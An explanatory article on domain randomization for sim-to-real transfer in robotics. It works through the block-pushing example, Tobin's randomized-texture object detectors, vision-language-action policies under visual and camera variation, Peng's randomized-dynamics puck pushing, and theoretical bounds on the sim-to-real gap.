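# Domain randomization in robot learning: what training on varied simulations makes a robot invariant to

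## How domain randomization works and what invariance can mean

Domain randomization is a way to train robots in many varied simulated worlds (the "domains") rather than in one simulator built to match the real world as closely as possible. A program draws the colours, lighting, masses, friction and delays of each world at random, and a single neural network is trained in all of them. Engineers hope the network will then handle the real world as one more variation. The method has contributed to some of the best-known results in robot learning, including dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

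### Why robots learn in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that each trial on a real robot takes time, equipment, energy and people to supervise and reset the robot. A failed attempt may also damage an object. In simulation a fall does no damage, and current simulators can run thousands of robots at once.

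Every simulator is wrong somewhere. Roboticists use the term *reality gap* for the differences between a simulator and the real world that make trained behaviour worse on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues list many causes, including simulators that ignore the bending of limbs, the lag in motors and the drop in battery voltage under load. Learning makes these errors worse because a training algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulated physics. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such behaviour can damage the robot.

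Better simulators help, but Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, report a consensus that accuracy alone will not close the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between how well a given controller does in simulation and in reality. A controller that is insensitive to the simulator's errors can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is poor, so closing the reality gap may not be necessary. Domain randomization aims to produce such a controller by making the simulator wrong in many different ways, so that the controller gains little by relying on any single error.

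### The training objective

A *policy* is the trained function that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Here it is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers θ. The *reward* is a score that the designer's program computes from the true simulated state during training. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *Environment parameters*, written ξ, are the simulator settings that vary, such as texture, friction, mass and delay.

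Write J(θ, ξ) for the return that policy θ can expect in a world with settings ξ. Ordinary training fixes ξ at the engineer's best guess and looks for the θ with the highest J. Domain randomization puts a probability distribution p(ξ) in place of the guess and looks for the policy with the highest average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J(\theta,\xi)\,\big]$$

Muratore and colleagues state the objective in this form, as does the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) in a monograph also called *Physical AI*. In practice, a program draws one ξ, builds the corresponding simulation, runs the policy for one attempt, adjusts θ according to the reward, and repeats with a new ξ. Most projects hold ξ fixed for the whole attempt, but Muratore and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for this. The Shanghai team recommends redrawing each parameter as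 often as it changes in reality, so an object's mass would stay fixed during an attempt while sensor noise would be redrawn at every reading.

The formula measures average performance across worlds, so a policy can score well despite doing badly in rare worlds if it does well enough in common ones. The designer determines which worlds are rare by choosing p(ξ).

### Ignoring, tolerating, compensating

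A policy can respond to a varied parameter in three quite different ways, and people describe all of them as robustness or invariance. A policy with *perceptual invariance* ignores the parameter, so its estimate or action stays the same when only appearance changes. A *robust policy* tolerates the parameter by using one compromise behaviour for all the physics it may meet. An *adaptive policy* infers the current physics from recent experience and changes its actions to keep the outcome the same.

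A small example shows how much these differ. A robot must push a block so that it slides along a table and stops at a target 0.5 m away. A block that starts at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The simulator sets μ to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability and gives the table a random colour. The reward is minus the squared distance between the block's final position and the target.

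Colour does not appear in the formula, so a policy can ignore it without losing reward. Any policy that pushed harder on blue tables than on green ones would lose reward on average, so training favours ignoring colour.

Friction affects how far the block slides. Suppose the policy sees only a camera image, which does not reveal μ, so it must use one speed v for both tables. With s = v²/(2g), the block slides 5s on the slippery table and 2.5s on the rough one. The optimal robust policy minimises the total squared error from the 0.5 m target, (5s − 0.5)² + (2.5s − 0.5)², which gives s = 0.12 m, or a speed of about 1.53 m/s. The block then slides 0.6 m on the slippery table and 0.3 m on the rough one, missing the target on both.

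The policy can do better if it is allowed to nudge the block before the main push. A nudge at 0.3 m/s moves the block 2.3 cm on the slippery table and 1.1 cm on the rough one. A policy that remembers this distance can put the block back, push it at about 1.4 m/s on the slippery table or 2.0 m/s on the rough one, and hit the target both times.

| How the policy gets its speed | Speed | Slide at μ = 0.2 | Slide at μ = 0.4 |
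|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, μ = 0.4 | 1.98 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| One simulator, μ = 0.3 (the average) | 1.72 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.38 m |
| Randomized friction, one compromise speed | 1.53 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.30 m |
| Randomized friction, nudge first | 1.40 or 1.98 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |

Randomization helps the policy that cannot measure friction. Its average squared error is lower than that of a policy trained at the average friction, and far lower than that of one trained on the rough table alone. But "invariant to friction" is now ambiguous, because it could describe either the compromise policy, which always takes the same action and gets results that differ by a factor of two, or the adaptive policy, which varies its action to get the same result.

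The objective is the same in all of these cases, so the response that training produces depends mainly on whether the best action depends on the parameter and whether the policy can infer the parameter's value in time to use it. Gao and colleagues make the second point about real robots, noting that an image can show an object's shape but leave its friction uncertain, while a nudge shows how the object responds to force. To use that information in a later push, the policy needs some form of memory. The friction must also stay the same between the nudge and the push, which is one practical reason for keeping ξ fixed during an attempt.

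A policy can lose useful information when it learns to ignore a parameter. The Shanghai team point out that a material's appearance and friction are related, and they want designers to build such dependencies into the randomization. If dark tables in the real world tend to be rubbery, a robot can use colour to estimate friction. A simulator that draws colour and friction independently trains the policy to ignore that cue.

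### The coverage assumption

All of this concerns simulated tables. It can apply to a real one only if training provides *coverage*, meaning that the real world lies within the range of simulations used. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) write this condition as p(ξ_real) > 0, meaning that the real world's parameters have a non-zero probability of coming up in training. For continuous quantities such as friction, any exact value has probability zero, so they instead require a region around the real values within which no policy's performance changes much, and training must sample from that region with positive probability.

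If the real table has μ = 0.1, coverage fails, and the compromise speed sends the block 1.2 m. The adaptive policy might still work. An engineer's formula would give the correct speed, about 1 m/s, from the longer nudge. But no nudge went that far during the network's training, and the objective doesn't constrain what the network does in that case.

The Shanghai team notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. If the designer makes the slippery table nine times as likely as the rough one, the best single speed drops, and on a rough table the block now stops at 0.26 m, barely halfway, even though training included rough tables. Widening every range does not solve this, because ranges that are too broad produce overcautious policies.

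A training run also samples only a finite number of worlds. If it drew just two, and both happened to be rough, the best speed for those worlds would look perfect in simulation but cause an overshoot of half a metre on a slippery table. Muratore, Gienger and Peters call this overestimate of performance the simulation optimization bias. They prove that it is never negative and that drawing more worlds cannot make it larger.

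The harder failure comes from an *unmodelled effect*, something in the real world that no setting of the simulator can reproduce. With a strip of tape across the table at 0.4 m, no single μ describes the surface, so there is no ξ_real to which the condition p(ξ_real) > 0 could apply. The Shanghai team give the robotic examples of a twisting cable and a soft gripper pad that gives under pressure. If the model leaves these effects out, no choice of parameters can make up for them. A policy may still succeed because it has learned to correct itself as it goes, or because the variation it trained on happened to resemble the missing effect, but whether it does has to be tested on the robot.

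### What randomization leaves alone

Randomization changes p(ξ) but not the program that computes the reward, so a mistake in that program is present in every world. The Shanghai team describe a simulated test that counts an insertion as successful because the part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. They recommend randomization for mismatches in physics and sensing, but for this kind of mismatch they recommend rewriting the definition of success.

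Even a correct reward does not fully determine what the trained policy does. A real robot often can't compute the reward because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, it may depend on information that only the simulator has, such as exact collisions. The policy leaves the simulator with whatever behaviour earned reward in the worlds it trained on. Suppose that in the block task a red mark shows the target, which is always 0.5 m away. A policy that sends the block to the mark and a policy that sends it 0.5 m earn the same reward, however much the simulator varies friction and colour. Their rewards can differ only if the simulator also varies the distance to the mark.

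The designer writes the reward, and randomization does not change it. The cases that follow therefore concern what randomization can change about the goal the trained policy pursues, and in particular when added variation rules out a *proxy goal*, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere.

### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs which work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how noise in the simulation affects this transfer, using an evolutionary algorithm to train small neural networks for a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They ran the simulation with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that. By their own subjective scoring, over five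 runs per condition and task, behaviour carried over best with the measured noise. Controllers came to depend on both too little noise and too much. One noise-free controller circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which the real robot could not do, and one double-noise controller needed the extra noise to push it forward and jittered on the spot without it. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that variation should come between trials, because a controller can learn to rely on noise that is always there. Features of the simulation with no real counterpart should vary so much that controllers ignore them, and features with a real counterpart should vary a little, so that controllers tolerate the simulator's errors. Work on randomized physics continued in the years between; Muratore and colleagues mention a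 2015 project that planned a small humanoid's movements against a fixed set of simulated models. The present wave began when Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, flew a real quadrotor through hallways using a network trained without real images, in synthetic corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. It still had some collisions but outperformed their baselines. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues used random textures to locate objects on a table, and work on randomized physics for robot arms soon followed.

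## Locating objects after training on random textures

Sadeghi and Levine's drone gave early evidence that a network trained on unrealistic images can work on real ones. In two university buildings it flew an average of 27 m and 14 m between collisions, about twice as far as their strongest baseline. That comparison is weak evidence for randomization, since both networks had trained on the same random hallways. Better evidence comes from a test in which networks had to mark the areas clear of obstacles in 620 images of real hallways. A network trained with random textures and lights did better than both one trained with fixed textures and one trained on a realistic scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings. In one flight the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, which was unlike anything in the simulated hallways.

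Picking up an object takes more precision than avoiding walls. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They say the drone's network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. They expected to need the same pretraining but found that they didn't.

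### Training the detector

The detector takes one image, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns the x, y and z coordinates of one object. Tobin and colleagues used eight geometric solids, such as a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism, and trained a detector for each. For every training image, a program placed the target at a random spot on a simulated table, along with up to ten other solids as distractors. It gave every surface, including the robot and the floor, a random texture: a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a two-colour checkerboard. It also varied the number, position and direction of the lights and how they produced highlights, and added random noise to the image.

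The researchers placed the simulated camera by hand to roughly match the real webcam. For each image, the program also shifted the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box, turned it by up to 0.1 radians in each direction, and changed its field of view by up to 5%.

The network was VGG-16, a standard design for image recognition, with smaller final layers. Training minimised the squared distance between the detector's answer d(I) for an image I and the true position p, which the simulator supplies for free:

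$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_\theta(I) - p \rVert^2$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average of all positions consistent with the image. Until the network learns to use the image, it therefore does best by always predicting the middle of the table. Training tended to get stuck on that prediction until the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network.

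The loss also explains why random colours push the detector to rely on shape and size. The program draws the target's texture the same way as every other texture, regardless of the target's position. A red patch is as likely to belong to a distractor as to the target, so searching for red doesn't help the detector find the target. The target's outline and size are the same in every scene, so the detector has to use those. It still needs some contrast between neighbouring surfaces to detect an outline, but the particular colours don't matter.

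The detectors can't ignore camera position, however. At the distances in the real test, 70 to 105 cm, turning the camera by 0.1 radians shifts the view by 7 to 10 cm, so the same pixel can correspond to different spots on the table. Yet in simulation the detectors erred by only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. They must have used something visible in the scene, perhaps the edges of the table or the robot, to correct for the camera's position. This resembles the nudge in the block-pushing example.

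### Results on real images

Tobin and colleagues tested the detectors on 480 webcam images, 60 for each solid. The target stood alone in a third of the images, had distractors around it in another third, and was also partly hidden by another object in the rest. The lighting was uncontrolled, and each image also showed part of the robot and some tape and wires on the floor. The average error was about 1.5 cm, at least three times the error in simulation. The researchers describe the difference as overfitting to simulated images.

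Some errors were much larger than the average. The detector for the tetrahedron was off by 0.8 cm when the object stood alone, but by 3.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, when something partly hid it. The researchers also report the best network from a small search over training settings. If they chose it by its error on these same images, the figures slightly understate the error. The real camera never moved during the test, so the 480 images don't show how well the detectors work across different real viewpoints.

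An error of 1.5 cm was small enough for grasping. A Fetch robot using two of the most accurate detectors and an off-the-shelf motion planner picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials, in increasingly cluttered scenes. The detectors could find the target even when it was close to objects of the same colour. The researchers also trained a detector for a can of Spam, using the geometric solids as distractors, and then surrounded the real can with other groceries. The robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials.

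### Which variation mattered

Tobin and colleagues removed parts of the randomization one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the average error on real images, in centimetres, for detectors trained on 20,000 images.

| Training | Target alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
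| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Adding distractors to the training images made by far the largest difference, but only when the real scene contained other objects. If the target is always the only thing on the table in training, "find the cone" and "find the object on the table" give the same answer in every image, however much the textures vary. Training can separate the two rules only if some images contain a second object.

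Adding noise to the training images hardly affected accuracy, though a small amount made training more stable. Randomizing the camera's position helped modestly even though the real camera didn't move, probably because the researchers had matched the simulated camera to it only by eye.

A separate experiment limited the number of textures. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the program had fewer than about 1,000 textured and lit versions of the scene to choose from. With 1,000 versions, training on 10,000 images was hardly better than training on 1,000 images. So when data was scarce, new textures helped more than new arrangements of objects. Pretraining on ImageNet also helped mainly when data was scarce. Pretrained detectors were fairly accurate after 5,000 images, but with enough simulated images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well, and for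 several solids they did best.

### The fixed table height

Tobin and colleagues always kept the simulated table at the same height because an image from one uncalibrated camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If the table's height is known, the line of sight to the object meets the table at one point, so the only unknowns are the object's two coordinates on the table.

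The detector therefore has the height of the table built into it. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees and the real table is 3 cm higher than the simulated one. If the detector places the object where the line of sight meets the simulated table height, its estimate will be 3 cm too far away and 3 cm too low. In principle, it could correct for this using the object's apparent size, which is slightly larger because the object is nearer. But the table height was always right in training, so ignoring apparent size added very little error. More random colours would not fix this, because the training data would still not cover other table heights.

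### From detectors to policies

Tobin's detector sent the object's estimated location to a conventional motion planner. Most recent systems instead train a policy that maps images to movements. Several groups have measured how much randomization contributes.

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors using an ordinary colour camera and joint readings. A teacher policy first learned the task knowing the door's exact position. A student policy without that information then learned to imitate the teacher and improved by trial and error. They varied both the physics and appearance of the doors. They tested policies trained with different amounts of visual variation on doors with unseen textures, apparently in simulation, with 120 trials per setting.

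With plain grey surfaces in training, the policy opened 5 to 20% of the doors, depending on the type of door. Random solid colours and lighting, which the researchers compare to Tobin's method, raised this to between 66 and 70%. A large library of realistic materials, also with random lighting, raised it to between 81 and 86%, and using only a tenth of the library gave nearly the same result. Without random lighting, the success rate fell by 8 to 25 percentage points. On real doors, the full policy succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators controlling the same robot remotely.

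Such experiments show that visual variation matters, but they often vary several things at once. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025), for example, a low-cost robot arm grasped a cube more reliably after training with random camera positions, lighting, object colours and table heights than after training with all four fixed. This comparison can't show which of the four helped.

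Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, separated the factors, and one of them was the table height that Tobin had fixed. They used a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and ran it on a real robot with no further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. Over more than 10,000 real trials, they changed the tablecloth, lighting, objects, distractors and object positions. These are the success rates on the real robot, averaged over the five tasks:

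| What varied in training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractor objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial factors helped more than the three that change only the scene's appearance. Jin and colleagues argue that spatial variation ties the robot's movements more closely to what it sees. Table height might also help so much for a simpler reason. A new wall texture changes only the picture, while a new table height also changes the demonstrated movement, so the policy trains on a wider range of movements.

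Distractors alone had almost no effect in Jin's experiments, although they were very important for Tobin's detector. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tobin's 7.2 cm comes only from images with distractors, while Jin's average also includes many trials without them. The written instruction may also help Jin's policy pick out the right object.

Jin's policy did best when all five factors varied, so spatial and visual variation also work together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise used both in *VLK* to train a humanoid to walk to objects and carry boxes. They varied the lighting and the camera's placement and focal length, even though they had already calibrated the simulated camera to match the one on the robot's head. In their laboratory, the real robot walked to the named object in all 20 trials but put a box down on a raised surface in only 8 of 20.

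In Jin's experiments, redrawing the background or the camera position at every simulated frame, rather than once per attempt, each raised real success by about 6 points on average. This departs from the advice to redraw each parameter as often as it changes in reality, since a real background does not change at every frame. But this policy has no memory and acts on the current image alone, so it cannot benefit from a background that stays the same between frames. Redrawing at every frame gives it more pictures from the same 100 demonstrations. The researchers kept table height and distractors fixed during each attempt because changing them midway would have disrupted the task.

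The policy also became more robust without randomization. In a separate experiment, trial-and-error training in a simulator without randomization raised the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. Adding randomization to that training raised it to 42.8%.

### Random or realistic images

More recent results favour realism, at least in moderation, although Tobin's textures were deliberately unrealistic and Sadeghi and Levine's realistic scan had done worse than random textures. Jin and colleagues found that better rendering improved real-world success, with little further gain beyond a medium setting. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rendering the same simulated demonstrations for a humanoid that fetches and carries objects. One was ordinary computer graphics, and the other was Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real place from photographs as a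 cloud of soft coloured blobs. The real robot succeeded in 3 of 20 trials with ordinary graphics and 7 of 20 with splatting. The difference was larger for picking up the object, at 3 of 20 against 10 of 20.

*RoboRender* (2026) uses a generative video model to repaint simulated scenes so that they look real but keep their geometry. It argues that standard randomization produces visually incoherent frames that still fail to match real materials and lighting.

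These findings may be compatible with the older ones. The scan in the drone experiment was realistic but not varied, since it showed a single hallway. Xue's best doors were both realistic and varied. Training on scans of the place where the robot will work, as in Yang's project, may make variety less necessary, but success there is then weaker evidence that the policy would work elsewhere.

### Changing the viewpoint

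Vision-language-action models usually start from networks pretrained on very large collections of images, so they might already be insensitive to appearance. The simulated benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this by changing one aspect of familiar tasks at a time. For instance, it alters the colour, direction and highlights of the light, or it moves the camera up to twice as far away, swings it around the scene or tilts it by a few degrees.

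*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. The success rate of its model, w²VLA, fell by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, 1.1 when the background changed and 0.5 under sensor noise, but it fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. Noise hardly affected Tobin's detector, but it lowered the success rates of two other models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by 14.8 and 20.4 points.

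A policy can ignore a change in lighting because the correct movement stays the same. When the camera moves, however, an object at the same place in the image is at a different place in the room, so the correct movement changes. The policy has to work out where the camera is, as Tobin's detector did for small shifts, and it can learn this only from training data in which the camera's position varies.

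Tests of viewpoint can also be too easy. Many robot arms carry a second camera on the wrist, and if a benchmark moves only the main camera, a policy can rely on the unchanged wrist view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blanked out the wrist camera in both training and testing. *Colosseum V2* (2026) applies 19 kinds of change and groups camera position with colours, textures and lighting as visual changes. An average over that group could also conceal a collapse like w²VLA's.

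### Removing appearance from the input

An engineer can withhold colour from a policy instead of teaching the policy to ignore it. *Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) converts each scene into a small set of points in space. On the real robot, a vision-language model identifies the objects relevant to the instruction, two further models find and outline them in the image, and a stereo camera supplies their distance. The policy receives 128 points for each object, some points on the robot's gripper and, if it handles several tasks, the instruction. In simulation, the points come directly from the objects' 3D models. The policy never receives texture or lighting, but both can still cause errors in the models that produce the points.

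The policies were trained without any real data on three tasks with bowls, mugs and plates. They succeeded in 76% of real trials when trained for one task and 80% when trained for all three. Policies that took images as input failed every time. However, the simulated scenes looked quite unlike the real ones, and the comparison did not include randomization on the scale that Xue used.

The conversion to points also makes the policy robust to clutter, as distractors did in Tobin's training. A similar policy that received points from the whole workspace, including irrelevant objects, failed in every trial with background clutter. Point Bridge did about as well with the clutter as without it, because its input left out the clutter.

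Viewpoint was still a problem. A camera sees only the near side of a bowl, so the available points depend on where the camera is. The policy reached 76% success only when it was trained on simulated points as seen from the real camera's position. When Haldar and colleagues trained it on eight other viewpoints, success fell to about 47%, and with points from all sides of each object it fell to 28%. They also acknowledge that the points leave out context that a robot may need in a cluttered room, and that the extra processing slows the policy from 15 decisions a second to 5.

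### Mixing in real images

The other main alternative is to collect some real data. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data to real data improved the performance of a robot arm and a humanoid on real tasks by 38% on average. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) combined 45,225 randomized simulated images with 4,556 real ones. They trained one network to compress simulated images, another to compress real ones, and a shared network to reconstruct both, so that the two kinds of image had similar compressed descriptions. The system classified about 91% of real navigation images correctly, well above the accuracy from training on either source alone.

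Combining real and simulated data does not always help. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, adding 45 real demonstrations per task brought the success rates of policies that used points to between 98 and 100%. For policies that used images, combining the two kinds of data helped in two tasks, but in a third it reduced success from 9 in 30 with real data alone to 2 in 30. Yang and colleagues found that training on 800 simulated demonstrations per task gave 67% success on the real robot, but adding 100 real demonstrations reduced this to 53%.

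A small follow-up by Yang's group suggests why. They collected 25 real demonstrations with a banana in the lower part of a table and 25 simulated ones with it in the upper part. A policy trained only on the simulated set picked up and placed a real banana from the upper part in 4 of 5 trials. After training on both sets, it succeeded in only 2 of 5. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with those from its camera. With the movements unchanged, the policy succeeded in 5 of 5 trials in both parts of the table.

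Yang and colleagues attribute the trouble to the visual mismatch between real and simulated images. Five trials per condition is very few, but there is a plausible mechanism. In the mixed set, every real-looking image showed the banana low on the table and every simulated-looking one showed it high, so a policy could guess the banana's position from the image's style. Every image on the real robot looks real, so that guess would always point to the lower part of the table. Tobin's program had prevented this kind of shortcut by choosing textures without regard to the target's position.

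## Pushing a puck under unknown physics, and what has been proved about transfer

A robot that pushes an object can't ignore friction the way Tobin's detector could ignore colour. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized the physics of a simulated pushing task and tested on a real arm whether memory helps a policy cope with physics it cannot see. Theorists have since proved limits on how much a policy loses by not knowing the physics, at least in simplified settings.

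### The puck task

The robot, a Fetch arm with seven joints, had to push a puck to a random target on a table. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target, slightly more than the puck's radius. About 25 times a second, the policy received the target's position and 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck, and returned a change of angle for each joint. On the real robot, a motion-capture system tracked the puck, so the task did not involve recognising objects in images.

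At each step, the reward was 0 if the puck was at the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained policy almost never reaches the target, so nearly all its attempts score the same and give little information about how to improve. Peng and colleagues addressed this with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats the place where the puck ended up in a failed attempt as the target and recomputes the reward. Because the real target moved between attempts, a policy that always pushed the puck to one spot would have scored badly.

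At the start of each attempt, a program drew new values for the physics. There were 95 random parameters in all, since every link and joint of the arm had its own. These were the ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Gains of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
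| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Extra delay between actions | random, averaging 1 to 8 ms |

The program also added noise to all of the policy's observations. It redrew the noise and the delay at every step and kept the other values fixed throughout each attempt.

Some of these ranges are wide, with friction varying 50-fold and joint damping 100-fold. Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator. When they sent identical commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints followed clearly different paths.

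### Why a policy without memory has to compromise

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state s alone. Write Q(s, a, ξ) for the return that follows action a when the physics is ξ. Roughly speaking, the best such a policy can do is to pick the action with the highest average over all the physics that could have led to s:

$$a(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a,\xi) \mid s\,\big]$$

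A policy with memory can replace s in the condition with the whole history of states and actions, which usually leaves far fewer candidates. A puck at rest looks the same whatever the friction. After a push it comes to rest somewhere else, but a memoryless policy has no record of how hard the push was.

A memoryless policy can still push again if the puck misses. Suppose each push, like the compromise push in the sliding-block example, sends the puck r times as far as intended. After n pushes, the remaining distance is |1 − r|ⁿ times the original, which shrinks only if r is below 2. If friction can vary 50-fold, a push gentle enough to keep r below 2 on the slipperiest table covers less than 4% of the remaining distance on the roughest one. A policy that remembers its last push can adjust the next one, as the nudging policy did with the block. This calculation underestimates Peng's memoryless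 policy, because the arm could keep its gripper against the puck while moving it, which would make friction matter less.

Peng and colleagues gave the policy memory with an LSTM, a type of network layer that learns what information to carry from one step to the next. It received the current state and the previous action, so the policy could compare an action with its result. In an earlier design by Yu and colleagues, one module predicted chosen physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and passed them to the policy. Peng and colleagues did not specify which quantities the LSTM should estimate. They argue that such a list is hard to draw up for a complicated robot and may not fit the real physics.

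Training also used a *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return and guides changes to the policy. The critic received the true simulated parameters, so it could distinguish a poor action from a decent one taken on a difficult table. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the policy could run on real hardware, where those parameters are unknown.

### Results on the real arm

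| Policy | Success in random simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized physics, LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized physics, last 8 steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized physics, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed physics, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomization is clear even from so few trials, with 8 successes in 12 against none in 10. But the policy without randomization was trained in a simulator that hadn't been carefully calibrated, and Peng and colleagues expect that better calibration would have improved their results. So the comparison shows that training with neither randomization nor careful calibration fails, but it doesn't show whether randomization works better than calibration.

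The benefit of memory is less certain. If the LSTM and the memoryless policy were equally good, the LSTM would still come out ahead by at least this much about one time in ten by chance. The LSTM also did better in simulation. A window of eight steps hardly helped on the real arm, perhaps because it covers only a third of a second, which is probably too short to include a whole push.

Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies that each had one source of variation removed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The two largest drops came from removing variation in timing and sensor readings, which change at every step. A policy can use memory to estimate the average delay or smooth out noisy readings, but not to predict the next delay or sensor error. Much of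 what this policy learned from randomization was therefore to tolerate variation it couldn't predict, alongside any adaptation to friction and mass.

In a last test, the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. The packet reduced friction, and its contents changed the contact in ways a rigid simulated puck does not reproduce. The LSTM policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The researchers report no such test for the memoryless policies, so the result doesn't show whether the LSTM identified the new friction or just kept correcting its errors. The policy did correct itself when the puck overshot, and it sometimes pressed down on one edge to tip the puck up before sliding it into place.

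### Randomization as a hidden draw

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model this kind of training mathematically. They treat each simulator as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. All the simulators share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in those probabilities. Each attempt takes place in a randomly chosen simulator, where the policy acts for H steps without being told which simulator it is in. They assume the real world is one of the simulators in the set.

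They then ask how much return the policy loses in the real world compared with a policy designed for exactly that world:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Here V is the expected total reward over H steps, and the star marks the best possible policy. Chen and colleagues call this the *sim-to-real gap*. It compares two policies in the same world, one of which is chosen with knowledge of the physics, whereas the reality gap compares a simulator with the real world. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the sim-to-real gap can't exceed H.

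Their proofs rest on a short argument. Suppose a reference policy exists that loses at most C in every one of M simulators. Domain randomization, done perfectly, finds the policy with the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Because losses cannot be negative, its loss in any one of the M, including the real world, is at most M × C. The factor M appears because training optimizes only the average, so all of the loss could fall in one simulator.

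The remaining step is to find a good reference policy. How good that policy can be depends on how easily a policy can tell the simulators apart and recover from its mistakes.

| Setting | Gap over H steps | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many simulators, all distinguishable | at most order log³ H | falls almost as fast as 1/H |
| Finitely many simulators, some nearly alike | at most about √H | falls like 1/√H |
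| Infinitely many, with enough of them close to reality | at most about √H | falls like 1/√H |
| Some states offer no way back | can reach order H | need not fall at all |

**Distinguishable simulators.** Chen and colleagues require that, for any two simulators, some action in some state leads to noticeably different outcomes. The reference policy goes to that state, tries the action repeatedly, and rules out the simulator that fits worse, repeating this process until one is left. From then on it acts optimally. The tests lose a nearly fixed amount of reward, so the average loss per step shrinks as the attempt gets longer. The amount grows slightly with the attempt's length because a wrong identification could lose up to H in reward, so longer attempts require a little more certainty.

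Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened this bound from log³ H to log H. The improvement is bigger than it looks because, with all constants set to 1, log³ H is larger than √H until H reaches about 24 million. At realistic values of H, the original bound for the easy setting was therefore no better than the bound for the hard one.

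When two simulators differ only slightly, a policy may never identify which one it is in, but a policy that suits one will usually do fairly well in the other. Losses are largest when the difference is too small to detect quickly but large enough to affect performance. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every policy must lose on the order of √H over an attempt of H steps. The average loss per step still tends to zero as H grows, but halving it takes an attempt four times as long.

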